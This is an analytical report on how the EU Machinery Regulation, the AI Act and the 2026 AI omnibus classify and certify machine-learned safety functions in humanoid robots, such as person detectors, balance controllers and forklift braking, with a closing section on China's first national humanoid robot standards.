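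The person detector is much easier to classify. It performs a safety function, and the robot could move boxes without it, so its status under machinery law depends on whether a supplier sells it separately. Under the AI Act, it meets both tests. The Commission's example for machinery is a vision system that detects people in a robot cell and stops or slows the robot to prevent injury.

Classification becomes harder if the maker merges the detector into the VLA policy, so that one network both moves the boxes and slows down for people. The robot then has no separate protective part that it could work without. If the network's behaviour is self-evolving, entry 6 of Annex I may still cover it, in which case the notified body would have to examine the entire policy. Article 6(1a) of the AI Act would not exclude the network, because that paragraph applies only to systems used solely for purposes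 unrelated to safety.

The stop controller has no learned parts, but it performs a safety function when it cuts power to the motors. *Vertical Recommendation for Use Sheets* (European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, 2026) treats such logic units as safety components, so a controller from an outside supplier needs its own CE marking. The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply to the controller, because it is not an AI system. They could apply to a learned monitor that supervises the controller, since the Commission lists supervising safety systems as an example of a safety function.

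The balance controller is the hardest part to classify. In normal work, keeping the robot upright is just part of moving boxes. During a stop, the robot may have to stay upright or sit down under control so that it does not fall on somebody. The controller then arguably performs a safety function, because the protective measure depends on it. Under the AI Act, the controller meets the failure test at all times, because a robot that loses its balance can injure people.

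Whether entry 5 or entry 6 covers a robot's balance controller may depend on who sells it. Entry 6 can cover a self-evolving controller that the robot maker builds in, but not the same controller sold separately by a supplier. Entry 5 covers only safety components, and because the robot cannot work without a balance controller, the supplier's controller can qualify only if a normal one could replace it. If no normal one exists, neither entry covers the supplier's controller. The legislators are unlikely to have wanted identical controllers to be treated differently, and a court could avoid this by interpreting "normal components" broadly.

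### Automatic braking on a forklift

In Ståhl and Romani's hypothetical forklift example, the AI fails to brake for a colleague, but the human driver brakes just in time. The manufacturer might call such a system driver assistance and argue that the driver is the real protection.

Whether a learned part counts as a safety component under machinery law depends first on the manufacturer's risk assessment. If the manufacturer relies on a forklift's automatic braking to reduce the risk of collision to an acceptable level, the braking is a protective measure and therefore a safety function. If the manufacturer considers the risk acceptable with an attentive driver alone, it can argue that the risk only returns to that level when the automatic braking fails.

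The weakness of this argument is that drivers get used to automatic braking and may watch the aisle less carefully. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery considered a similar problem, in which a manufacturer adds an interlock, a switch that responds when someone opens a guard, although the law does not require one. Workers may assume that the interlock stops every dangerous movement and no longer turn off the power. The group concluded that the additional device must meet the full safety requirements. Its advice concerns guards, but the same reasoning suggests that a manufacturer should treat automatic braking as a safety function even when it is an optional extra.

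Under machinery law, a braking kit that another company sells for existing forklifts is a safety component, because a forklift can drive without the kit. A braking system that the forklift's manufacturer builds in does not count as one.

Under the AI Act, a forklift system that brakes to avoid hitting people meets the purpose test. If the provider described it only as user assistance, the failure test would still apply. The Commission gives the example of lane assistance in cars, which a provider may intend as a convenience but which can cause a collision if it steers unexpectedly. The forklift's system differs in that it fails to prevent a danger rather than creating one, but the draft guidelines also cover AI that lets a machine remain in an unsafe state, and they count false negatives, such as an undetected person, as failures. On this reading, the forklift's braking system is a safety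 component however its provider describes it.

Ståhl and Romani, who write for the European Trade Union Confederation, fear that any further narrowing of the definition could push AI-supported braking out of the high-risk class. They want workers to be able to trace failures, and they describe a scenario in which no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The July amendment left the failure test in place, so such systems are still within the definition. But the unions have reason to watch that test closely, since a provider can influence the purpose test through its own instructions and sales material. Without the failure test, a forklift maker could try to avoid the classification by marketing automatic braking as a convenience. The example robot's VLA policy would no longer be a safety component, because the failure test is the only one it is likely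 to pass.

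## Who must check the machine before it is sold in the EU

The manufacturer of a machine always assesses the risks and takes responsibility for the result. Whether an outside organisation must also check the machine depends on Annex I of the Machinery Regulation. In Article 25, the European Union set out three tracks:

- If Annex I does not list the product, the manufacturer carries out all the checks itself.
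- If Part B of the annex lists it, the manufacturer may do the same only if it follows harmonised standards that are specific to that category and cover every relevant requirement. Otherwise it must use a notified body.
- If Part A lists it, the manufacturer must use a notified body, whichever standards it follows.

Part B has 19 entries, including circular saws, chainsaws and metal presses that workers load by hand. Part A has six. Four are mechanical: detachable drive shafts, the guards for those shafts, lifts for servicing vehicles, and cartridge-operated tools such as some nail guns. The other two, entries 5 and 6, cover self-evolving systems that perform safety functions. A manufacturer that follows the right standards can therefore sell a circular saw without an outside check, but not a self-evolving person detector.

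Neither part lists robots as such, so the example robot as a whole follows the first track. Only its person detector might need an outside check.

### What each procedure involves

EU product law calls its conformity assessment procedures modules and gives each one a letter. Under module A, internal production control, the manufacturer compiles the technical file, makes sure production matches it, signs the declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. The manufacturer must keep the file for at least ten years, but nobody outside the company reads it unless an authority asks for it.

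If sensor data control the safety of an autonomous machine, the file should describe, where appropriate, what the system can and cannot do, its data, and how the manufacturer developed and tested it. Authorities can also demand the source code or "programming logic" of safety software when they need it to check compliance. The Regulation defines source code as something humans can understand, so trained weights do not qualify. To get the weights, an authority would have to treat them as programming logic or rely on the manufacturer's general duty to hand over whatever is necessary to demonstrate conformity.

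Under module B, EU type-examination, a notified body studies the technical file and examines at least one specimen that represents the planned production. It checks that the manufacturer has correctly applied any harmonised standards it followed, and must test whether any of the manufacturer's own solutions meet the legal requirements. The certificate is valid for up to five years. Module C always follows, and requires the manufacturer itself to ensure that every unit matches the approved type.

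Examining one specimen works well for a frozen detector, because every copy has the same weights, but a detector that learns in use starts to differ from the specimen after delivery. The manufacturer must also report any modification to the approved type that may affect conformity, and the notified body must approve it as an addition to the certificate. A manufacturer that retrains its detector every three months could need four additions a year.

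Under Module H, full quality assurance, the notified body audits the manufacturer's system for designing, making and testing its products, and reviews the technical file for one model in each category. At least one auditor must have experience with the technology concerned. After approving the system, the notified body audits the manufacturer periodically and may also visit unannounced and test products.

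Module H may suit manufacturers that retrain their models often. They have to report changes to their quality system, but new weights from an approved training process are not obviously such a change. A notified body would need a lot of confidence in the process to approve it on that basis, though, because two training runs that follow the same written procedure can produce detectors with different weaknesses.

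Under module G (unit verification), the notified body examines and tests each machine individually. If no harmonised standard or common specification exists, the body decides which tests are appropriate. Testing every unit is practical for a custom-built machine but hardly practical for a thousand warehouse humanoids.

If a manufacturer uses a procedure that involves a notified body, that body's identification number must follow the CE marking. A warehouse operator can therefore see that an outside check took place, but on a robot the check may have covered only the person detector.

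### Where the assessed system ends

Entry 6 limits the notified body's assessment to the embedded self-evolving system, so the maker of the example robot assesses everything else under module A. If stopping does not depend on a self-evolving part, no outside body has to check whether the robot can stop without falling on the person it has detected.

In practice, an assessor cannot judge the detector entirely on its own. Suppose the robot walks at speed v towards a person who is approaching at speed w. The detector and controller take time t to respond, and the robot then slows evenly to a stop over time s. To stop before they meet, the robot must recognise the person at a distance of at least

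d = (v + w)t + (v/2 + w)s

With a robot speed of 1.5 metres per second, a walking speed of 1.6, a response time of 0.4 seconds and a stopping time of 1 second, d is about 3.6 metres. If the maker raises the robot's speed to 2 metres per second and leaves the braking force unchanged, d rises to about 4.9 metres. A detector that works reliably up to 4 metres is good enough for the slower robot but not for the faster one.

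The guidance from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery does not explain where the embedded system ends. A careful notified body would at least record the speeds and stopping times for which its conclusion holds. It would make sense to list these as conditions on the type-examination certificate.

### Why these systems are in Part A

The European Parliament and the Council wrote the original list themselves. Article 6(7) governs later changes by the Commission, but it also gives a useful test of whether the entries belong in Part A. A category must present a serious inherent potential risk, judged by the probability and severity of harm, and meet at least one of these conditions:

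- Harmonised standards or common specifications (technical rules that the Commission adopts itself) do not cover the relevant requirements.
- Some risk remains after the manufacturer's protective measures, and data show that similar serious accidents keep happening because of it.
- Manufacturers repeatedly misapply the standards, and market surveillance has not solved the problem.
- The existing methods of risk assessment are uncertain for a new category of machine or technology.

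The condition about uncertain methods fits learned safety functions best, because engineers have no settled failure rates for learned detectors. The condition about missing standards also fits today, but it would stop applying once the Commission cited a suitable standard, even if engineers still disagreed about how to measure the risk. The other two conditions require a history of accidents or misapplied standards, and these systems are too new to have much of either.

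If a category still presents a serious risk but no longer meets any of the four conditions, it belongs in Part B. Entries 5 and 6 could therefore move there once good standards exist and assessment methods have settled. Manufacturers that fully applied those standards could then assess their own systems.

The accident data for such decisions are weak. In April 2026, the contractor CSIL updated the European Commission's machinery expert group on a Commission-ordered study of accidents with high-risk machinery. The national data were inconsistent and lacked detail, and the study could not use the European Injury Database, whose structure was incompatible. Meeting participants also wanted to know whether the machine had been at fault in each accident. For a learned detector, investigators would need the camera images and a record of how the model classified them.

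### Three designs for the example robot

Suppose first that the robot's detector continues to learn in the warehouse and that the risk assessment relies on it to slow the robot near people. Both readings of "self-evolving behaviour" then cover the detector. If the robot maker built the detector, entry 6 applies and the maker needs a notified body. If a supplier sells it as a separate product, entry 5 applies and the supplier needs one. In that case, the robot maker can assess the rest of the robot without a notified body, but must still show that the detector suits the robot's speed and stopping distance.

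Now suppose the maker adds a conventional laser scanner and uses it to protect people. The learned cameras can stay, perhaps to help the robot plan a smoother path around a worker, but the risk assessment must show that the robot is safe enough even if they never detect anyone. The learned system then performs no safety function, so entry 6 no longer applies and the maker can declare conformity itself, without changing the VLA policy or its retraining schedule. Entry 6 would still apply if the maker called the cameras a convenience but relied on them to reduce a risk.

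The scanner is assessed separately. Part B lists protective devices that detect people, so a scanner supplier can avoid a notified body only by fully applying standards that cover all the relevant requirements. These requirements now include protection against data corruption and cyberattack. At the April meeting, the Commission confirmed that Part B products with digital elements may need a notified body where no harmonised standard covers those elements. Even a conventional scanner may therefore need a notified body in early 2027.

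In the third design, the maker keeps the learned detector as the safety function but freezes it before sale and never retrains it. On the broad reading of the disputed term, which covers any behaviour that results from training, the detector still belongs in Part A. On the narrow reading, which requires change after sale, it does not, and the result depends on who sells it:

| Protective system | Built in by the robot maker | Sold separately by a supplier |
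|---|---|---|
| Detector that learns in use | Notified body (entry 6) | Notified body (entry 5) |
| Conventional scanner | Maker's own checks | Supplier's own checks if standards cover everything |
| Frozen detector, broad reading | Notified body (entry 6) | Notified body (entry 5) |
| Frozen detector, narrow reading | Maker's own checks | Probably a notified body (Part B) |

The last row is odd because whether a detector needs an outside check can depend on who builds it. A supplier's frozen detector is a protective device under Part B. The supplier would probably need a notified body, because it would struggle to find harmonised standards that fully cover detection by a neural network. If the robot maker develops the same detector and builds it in, the detector is not a separate product. Part B has no equivalent of entry 6 for embedded devices, so the maker could do the assessment itself.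 On the narrow reading, a robot maker could avoid an outside check by developing the detector itself, even if a specialist supplier would have done it better.

### How ready the system is for January 2027

A robot that complies with the old Directive can still be resold after 20 January 2027 if its maker first supplied it in the EU before that date. An identical robot first supplied in March 2027 must meet the new rules.

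Member states have been able to designate notified bodies under the Regulation since January 2024. Each designation names the procedures and product categories it covers, and the Commission must publish this information. A body that examines saws and presses may have no designation for entries 5 or 6, so the number of notified bodies does not show whether there is enough capacity for learned safety systems. Before applying to a body, a manufacturer has to check in the Commission's database that the body is designated for those entries.

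The notified bodies have started to prepare, and a special working group has drafted their advice on entries 5 and 6. As of February 2026, none of their regular groups was devoted to machine learning; these groups covered subjects such as woodworking, vehicle lifts and safety components. According to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, a body covering these entries must meet some of the AI Act's conditions for notified bodies, which concern independence and expertise, and be able to check the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, but it does not need a full designation under the Act. The bodies agreed this advice before the AI omnibus changed the law in July 2026, so parts of it may need revision. The machinery requirements for high-risk AI will change again through delegated acts due by 2028.

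Notified bodies can issue certificates before 20 January 2027, when manufacturers can start using them. The five-year limit runs from the date of issue, so a certificate issued early can be used for less than five years. Notified bodies must report type-examination certificates to the authority that designated them, but the procedure's rules do not require them to publish the certificates. The first certificate for a learned safety function could therefore go unnoticed unless the manufacturer or the notified body announces it.

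Certificates issued under the old Directive remain valid until they expire. At the April meeting, the Commission explained that products with these certificates must still meet any new requirements that apply to them. If they need another type-examination as a result, a notified body can issue a supplementary certificate that covers only cybersecurity, AI safety or both, so the manufacturer does not have to repeat the whole examination.

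Standards are further behind. As of 21 October 2026, the Commission had not yet cited any harmonised standards under the new Regulation, according to IBF Solutions' *New Machinery Regulation*. It was preparing a list, due before the end of the year, that would include most of the more than 800 standards cited under the old Directive. In September 2026, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* added the 2025 editions of the two main industrial robot standards, EN ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2, to the Directive's list. The same decision repeals that list from 20 January 2027, so these standards will give no presumption of conformity with the Regulation until the Commission cites them again.

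Some of the new citations will come with restrictions. Standards committees compared about 670 existing standards with the requirements that the Regulation added or changed. Where a standard does not fully cover one of these requirements, the Commission can exclude that requirement from the presumption of conformity. In October the Commission showed the expert group a possible example for a standard on rubber and plastics mills, with exclusions for protection against corruption, control systems and moving parts. A robot maker will therefore have to read a standard's restrictions as well as its title. A new annex template should make this easier in future standards, because it requires a full list of the legal requirements. CENELEC's *Harmonized standards in support of the Machinery Regulation* (2026) lists the template in the programme of a September webinar.

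Self-evolving behaviour needs new standards because old ones cannot simply be cited again. The Commission made these standards a priority in its standardisation request of January 2025 and set a deadline of 20 January 2026 for their adoption. IBF Solutions reports that the standards bodies missed this deadline for some of the priority work. The Commission could adopt common specifications instead, but only if the standards bodies have refused its request, missed the deadline or delivered unsuitable standards, and no suitable standard is expected within a reasonable time. A proposal in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026) would amend the treatment of common specifications in several product laws, including the Machinery Regulation.

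A Part A system still needs a notified body, but the lack of standards makes that body's job harder. Two assessors could choose different tests for the same detector and reach different conclusions.

### Whether outside review should be compulsory

The case for compulsory review is strongest while there are no standards, because a manufacturer that assesses its own detector can choose both the test and the pass mark, and it has a commercial reason to set them so that its product passes. The warehouse operator and the workers cannot judge the detector by looking at it. A fault in the weights is present in every robot that runs them, so a mistake in one assessment can put people at risk in many warehouses.

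A notified body can ask for more specimens, run its own tests and refuse a certificate. A manufacturer may not apply to several bodies at the same time, and a body that refuses a type-examination certificate must inform the others. These two rules make it harder for a manufacturer to try one body after another until one agrees.

Manufacturers can answer that assessors face the same uncertainty. If nobody knows how to estimate a detector's miss rate in an unfamiliar warehouse, a certificate might give customers more confidence than the evidence supports. Manufacturers can also point out that circular saws, which can obviously injure people, qualify for self-assessment, while learned detectors need outside review even though they have no comparable record of accidents. But saws qualify only if they fully comply with specific standards, and learned detectors do not yet have any, which weakens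 the comparison.

A more serious objection to compulsory review is that it could delay safety improvements. Suppose the maker finds that its detector often misses crouching workers and trains a better version within a week. If the new weights count as a modification of an approved type, the robots may have to run the worse version until the notified body approves the change. Compulsory review could also discourage makers from relying on learned detection, even where it would detect people whom a conventional scanner misses.

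Not everyone in industry rejects the rule. Construction equipment makers, for example, welcomed the Council's 2022 text. At the expert group's April 2026 meeting, stakeholders argued that if categories are added to Annex I, existing ones should be reviewed for possible removal. That complaint is more about the length of the list than about learned systems.

On balance, compulsory review is justified for now, because self-assessment without an agreed test gives workers little protection. It will be harder to defend once agreed methods exist for showing that a learned safety function is reliable enough, particularly if approvals delay safety improvements. The Commission must report by 20 July 2028 on how the Annex I procedures are working, and it can propose amendments then.

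## Moving AI rules for machines out of the AI Act

A notified body that examines a machine-learned person detector needs legal requirements to check it against. Under the EU's original plan, most AI-specific requirements would have come from the AI Act. In July 2026 the legislators changed this plan for machinery. The Commission must now write similar requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2028.

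### The original design

Annex I of the AI Act lists, in two sections, the EU product laws under which an AI system can be high-risk. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly alongside the laws in Section A, which originally included machinery law. Section B covers products such as cars and aircraft, for which the EU puts similar requirements into the product laws themselves.

The maker of a robot with a high-risk person detector would therefore have had to comply with both laws. Machinery law mainly covers whether the robot stops in time once the detector registers a person. The AI Act would also have required the maker to show that the detector's training images were representative, for instance that they included enough crouching workers. Recital 37 of the AI omnibus lists the AI-specific risks that the Act addresses: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, attacks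 by third parties and a lack of transparency.

Article 43(3) of the AI Act made its requirements part of the assessment under the product law, so manufacturers would not have needed two certificates to comply with both laws. Other articles let them add the work the Act required to the risk and quality management systems they already had.

### What the omnibus changed

On 27 July 2026 the AI omnibus moved machinery to Section B. For high-risk AI systems in machines, only these parts of the AI Act still apply directly:

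- Article 6(1), which determines whether an AI system is high-risk.
- Article 60a, under which member states may let makers test such systems in real conditions, following a plan agreed with an authority.
- Articles 102 to 112, which amend other laws, set transitional rules and provide for reviews.

The articles on regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test AI under an authority's supervision, will apply only once machinery law contains the new AI requirements.

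The two laws remain linked, because a robot maker still needs Article 6(1) of the AI Act to find out whether machinery law's new AI requirements cover its system. As worded, the change limits the AI Act only for high-risk systems. Oddly, this means that AI in machines that is not high-risk remains subject to the Act's lighter general rules, such as the duty to support staff's AI literacy.

### What the Commission has to write

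Article 8 of the Machinery Regulation now requires the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III by delegated acts. These must reflect the relevant parts of the AI Act. For the example robot's person detector, the AI Act's rules would mean roughly the following:

- The maker manages risks throughout the detector's life, including the risk that it misses people in poor light.
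- The images for training and testing are relevant to the warehouses where the robot will work, and sufficiently representative.
- The technical documentation explains how the maker built and tested the detector. The detector logs events automatically, and the maker keeps the logs under its control for at least six months.
- The instructions give the detector's accuracy and known limits, and a person can oversee it and intervene.
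- The detector is accurate, robust and secure against attack. If it learns in use, the maker must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the input for further learning.
- The maker runs a quality management system, monitors the detector after sale and reports serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days.

The Commission has some discretion because it must ensure that the "relevant" requirements are "reflected" but need not copy them. It must still keep the level of protection consistent with the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from a French body that works on occupational risks, concludes that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

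Some of these rules do not fit easily into Annex III, which sets design and construction requirements for products. Quality management and incident reporting, for example, are duties of a company, and a notified body cannot check them by examining a robot.

The list in Article 8 also leaves out the AI Act's duties for deployers, the organisations that use an AI system. Article 26 of the AI Act would have required employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and to assign competent people to oversee it. Machinery law mainly regulates the companies that make and sell machines, so the delegated acts are unlikely to restore these duties. Warehouse operators will still have general duties under the directive on work equipment, but those are not specific to AI.

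Parliament and the Council each have two months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend this period by two more. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission would therefore have to adopt the act by about the start of April 2028. Manufacturers will need the text well before then if they have to redesign a system or book a notified body.

### The stopgap standards

The omnibus also lets manufacturers use the AI Act's standards until machinery law has its own standards or common specifications for high-risk AI. If a high-risk AI system in a machine complies with the AI Act's standards, it is presumed to meet Annex III's requirements for such systems.

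EUROGIP presents this presumption of conformity as an arrangement for the period before the delegated acts. But a presumption is useful only if there are requirements to conform to, and Annex III does not yet have any specifically for high-risk AI. It will probably matter most after August 2028, if machinery standards are still missing. The rules on self-evolving behaviour that apply from January 2027 do not mention high-risk AI, though a manufacturer could argue that the presumption already covers them.

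The AI Act's standards are late, which was one of the legislators' reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. Their lateness also affects machinery standards. According to *MEG meeting minutes* (2025), from a November 2025 meeting of the machinery expert group, the planned standards for AI-powered safety features will build on the AI Act's general standards. The Commission's request for the machinery standards remains valid until 2034.

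### The timeline from 2026 to 2028

| Period | Machinery law | AI Act's high-risk rules |
|---|---|---|
| Until 19 January 2027 | The old Directive, with no rules specific to AI | Not yet in application for machines |
| From 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, with rules on self-evolving behaviour and a compulsory notified body for some learned safety systems | Not yet in application for machines |
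| From 2 August 2028 | The same, plus the new requirements for high-risk AI | Article 6(1) determines which systems are high-risk |

It is unclear how the last step will affect robot models already on sale. Article 111(2) of the AI Act, which still applies to machines, exempts high-risk systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly after the rules start to apply. According to Recital 39 of the omnibus, new units of the same type and model share this exemption.

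Under machinery law, by contrast, the rules that apply to each unit normally depend on when the manufacturer first supplies it. A robot built in September 2028 would then have to meet the new requirements even if the model dates from 2027. The manufacturer could argue that Article 111(2) keeps its system out of the high-risk class, so requirements for high-risk AI cannot apply to it. The Commission could settle this with a transitional rule in the delegated act.

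### Do the new requirements reach the example robot?

Suppose the maker of the example robot uses a conventional laser scanner to protect people, and the VLA policy only moves boxes. The new machinery requirements will cover only AI systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. That article sets two conditions:

- The AI system is a safety component of a product under one of the listed laws, or is itself such a product.
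- The product is "required to undergo a third-party conformity assessment".

The VLA policy is probably a safety component under the AI Act. But a robot that relies on a conventional scanner needs no outside assessment under machinery law, so the policy is not high-risk. Although it controls every movement that could hit a worker, neither the AI Act's high-risk duties nor the new machinery requirements will apply to it.

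Annex III's existing design rules still apply to the robot, but the maker would not have to show that the policy's training data were representative, or monitor the policy after sale in the way the AI Act prescribes.

This result appears to be deliberate. In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission says the AI Act builds on the classification in the product law and does not change a product's risk profile. The drafters of machinery law did not put robots in the class that needs extra scrutiny, and the AI Act follows that choice.

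The outcome changes with the protective system:

| Protective system | Is it high-risk? | Is the VLA policy high-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional scanner | Not an AI system | No |
| Built-in detector that learns in use | Yes | Disputed |
| Built-in frozen detector, broad reading of "self-evolving" | Yes | Disputed |
| Built-in frozen detector, narrow reading | No | No |
| Supplier's frozen detector | Yes, according to the Commission's draft | Probably not |

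On the narrow reading, which requires a system to change after sale, a built-in frozen detector falls outside Annex I and so outside the high-risk class. This is hard to defend, because the new AI requirements would then not apply to a neural network whose only purpose is to protect people.

A supplier's frozen detector is different because it falls under Part B of Annex I, which allows self-assessment if harmonised standards cover everything. The Commission's position in its draft guidelines is that the choice of procedure does not affect whether a system is high-risk. It therefore rejects the argument that the law does not "require" an outside assessment when self-assessment is possible. William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*, a law firm's commentary, calls this the draft's most significant practical clarification. Recital 20 of the omnibus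 supports the Commission's view by treating self-assessment as compatible with high-risk status, although it discusses only products in Section A.

If a robot has a built-in high-risk detector that learns in use, the law can be read two ways on whether the robot's vision-language-action (VLA) policy is also high-risk. Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, the answer depends on whether the product needs an outside assessment. On one reading, the robot is the product and needs that assessment because Part A of Annex I to the Machinery Regulation covers "machinery that has embedded systems" of this kind. Every AI safety component in the robot is then high-risk, including the policy. But the entry covers such machinery only in respect of those systems, which suggests that the policy is not high-risk. Industry representatives told IBF Solutions that the meaning of the entry had not been finally clarified.

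The limiting reading is more convincing, because the law does not require anyone outside the company to assess the policy. Under the wider reading, replacing a learned detector with a conventional scanner would also remove the AI requirements from the policy, even though the policy had not changed.

A robot with a wireless connection also falls under the Radio Equipment Directive, which is still in Section A, but this does not bring the robot under the AI Act. Although the Directive can require an outside assessment of how a device uses the radio spectrum, the new Article 6(1c) of the AI Act disregards assessments unrelated to health and safety. For safety itself, the Directive lets manufacturers carry out their own checks.

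The AI Act is more likely to apply directly through its separate list of high-risk uses, which includes some uses in employment. If a robot's software also evaluates individual workers' performance, that function could count as high-risk from 2 December 2027. The Act's duties would then concern the evaluation of workers and would not make the robot's movements safer.

The Commission could bring learned policies into the high-risk class by adding robots that use them to Annex I of the Machinery Regulation, if those robots meet the criteria for listing. It cannot do so through the new delegated acts on AI, which may cover only systems that are already high-risk. The amendments in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), adopted in March, would have given the Commission a wider power to add machinery requirements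 for "emerging risks or technologies". It could then have written rules for learned policies whether or not they were high-risk.

### The dispute over the move

Moving machinery to Section B was a key German demand, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*. Bracy reports in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* that Chancellor Friedrich Merz had told business leaders he wanted to free industrial AI from a "regulatory straightjacket". Parliament wanted to move 12 product laws, but the Council accepted only machinery. Arba Kokalari, who led the negotiations for Parliament, denied that this was a concession to Germany alone and said many European companies had complained about confusing rules for machines.

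In June 2026 Parliament approved the omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that the conservative ECR group planned to abstain because it thought the simplification did not go far enough. The Greens and the Left saw no need to reopen the AI Act.

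Supporters of the move argue that applying two sets of requirements to one machine duplicates work and creates uncertainty. The Council of the EU's statement on the final adoption, *Artificial Intelligence*, presents the package as a way to give companies more legal certainty. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology industry association, welcomed the exemption for machinery but regretted that medical devices did not get one.

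The omnibus gives this argument mixed support. Recital 42 says the two laws "might lead to overlaps", but Recital 37 describes the AI Act as complementing product laws "without duplicating them". The AI Act also already provided for a single assessment. The complaint about uncertainty is stronger. The *Joint industry position*, which predates the omnibus, points out that functional safety is built deep into a machine's architecture, so manufacturers need to know early which assessment procedure will apply. Moving machinery to Section B does not solve this, because the classification still depends on Article 6(1) and on the disputed wording of Annex I.

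The unions mainly object that the move leaves a two-year gap. Ståhl and Romani write that the AI Act's obligations "no longer apply" to AI safety components in machinery, while the replacement rules may not arrive until August 2028. They accept that standards can help in the meantime, but argue that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. The consumer organisation BEUC criticised the omnibus for removing critical AI systems from the rules and creating "dangerous loopholes".

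The legislators answered this objection by aligning the dates. The omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for AI in all products to 2 August 2028, and the delegated acts must apply by the same day. The duties had not yet started to apply to machines, and they would have started no earlier if machinery had stayed in Section A. Workers do lose a year of protection, since the original date was 2 August 2027, but the loss comes from the postponement rather than the move.

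Some rules on AI will also apply before August 2028. From January 2027, Annex III of the Machinery Regulation requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to allow data on their safety-related decisions to be recorded, and those data must remain available for a year. This partly answers the unions' concern that nobody could trace why an automatic brake failed. But the data are only for showing an authority that the machine complies, so this rule gives drivers and safety representatives no right to them. On the narrow reading, the rule would not cover a frozen detector.

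The unions have a stronger case when they ask for a timetable and for guarantees about the content. In Section A, the high-risk duties would have taken effect automatically in August 2028. They now depend on delegated acts from the Commission, and the omnibus has no fallback if those acts are late. In March, the European Parliament proposed a safer arrangement, under which the AI Act's main requirements would have counted as machinery requirements without any further act. But its list of requirements was shorter than the final one and did not include quality management, monitoring after sale or incident reports. If the Commission misses the deadline, the law could classify a person detector as high-risk but set no specific requirement for the quality of the images used to train it.

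## China: national standards that set capability floors

China's first national standards for humanoid robots mostly set minimum levels of performance, such as how often a robot must succeed when it picks something up. The EU's rules depend instead on which parts of a machine protect people and on how those parts acquired their behaviour. The Chinese standards are voluntary and take effect on 1 April 2027, ten weeks after the EU Machinery Regulation starts to apply. China's industry ministry began consulting only in December 2026 on plans to write binding safety standards for humanoids.

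### Who makes the rules

China's market regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation, issues national standards, numbered GB if mandatory and GB/T if recommended. Ministries issue sector standards for the industries they oversee, and under the Standardization Law these are always recommended. Industry associations also publish standards. For example, CEEIA's *人形机器人平均无故障工作时间测试与评定* (2025) explains an association draft on how to measure a humanoid's average running time between failures.

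The industry ministry set up MIIT/TC08, its committee for humanoids and embodied AI, on 26 December 2025 to write sector standards. The committee has 76 members and the ministry's chief engineer chairs it, according to SESEC's *MIIT Establishes New Technical Committee for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence*, a bulletin from a European project that follows Chinese standardization. More than half of the members come from companies, all Chinese-owned. The vice-chairmen include the founder of the robot maker Unitree and a co-founder of its competitor AGIBOT. The committee began with six working groups: general matters, limbs and components, "brain-inspired" computing (which includes learned models), complete machines, applications, and safety. It added a seventh, for data, in July 2026, according to Ma (2026), *Nation sets standards to propel humanoid robot industry toward mass production*.

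The National Technical Committee for Robot Standardization, not MIIT/TC08, led the writing of the first six national standards, according to Anhuinews' *Anhui Takes an Active Part in Developing China's First National Standards* (2026). A national AI subcommittee, SAC/TC28/SC42, is drafting further documents on embodied AI. SESEC suspects that the arrival of MIIT/TC08 will complicate an existing rivalry over AI standards.

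None of these committees can bind robot makers through sector standards or recommended national standards. For a mandatory standard, the Standardization Administration must approve a project and assign it to a ministry. In June 2026 it approved 29 such projects (国家标准委, 2026). They include safety standards for woodworking saws, hedge trimmers and walk-behind cultivators, and a new standard on the security of AI agents, but none covers humanoids. Many of the projects revise older mandatory standards, so woodworking saws sold in China already have binding safety rules written for their type of machine.

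### The standard system and the 2028 target

On 28 February 2026, the MIIT/TC08 committee published a "standard system" for humanoids and embodied AI, which is a plan of the standards the industry needs. The plan itself contains no technical requirements. It has six parts: common foundations, brain-inspired intelligence and computing, limbs and components, complete systems, applications, and safety and ethics. The part on intelligence covers training, running and deploying models, according to SESEC's *China’s First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence*. The committee also listed 52 standards to write first.

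In August the ministry followed with a draft guideline for a national standard system. It targets at least 100 key standards by 2028, with more than 200 companies promoting and applying them (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026). The draft calls for a method of grading robots' capabilities, a system of unique identifiers, and requirements for robots in structured and semi-structured industrial settings. Comments closed on 23 September, and the ministry does not appear to have published a final version by early December.

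The committee is hurrying partly because the technology changes faster than standards usually do. Yin Chengxin of the MIIT/TC08 secretariat told 杨 (2026), a reporter for an electronics trade newspaper, that humanoids change from month to month and sometimes from week to week. The committee therefore wants to prepare standards while companies are still building prototypes and training models.

On 16 November the ministry issued five sector standards from MIIT/TC08 on evaluating robots' intelligence, key components and training humanoids, according to 中金在线's *工信部发布5项人形机器人标准* (2026). *我国拟制定标准推动人形机器人走进更多场景* (周, 2026) describes other planned standards for specific workplaces, namely electrical substations, where wheeled robots cannot reach about 30% of the inspection points, and appliance factories. The same batch of planned standards includes one for after-sales service, which would be a natural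 place for rules on software updates.

### What the six national standards require

The six standards became public on 15 October 2026, according to 央视网's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026), a state television report. Five form a series of technical requirements, and the sixth specifies a simulation test platform. All six are recommended standards, which carry the prefix GB/T. The perception part, for example, is GB/T 48317.2-2026, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026).

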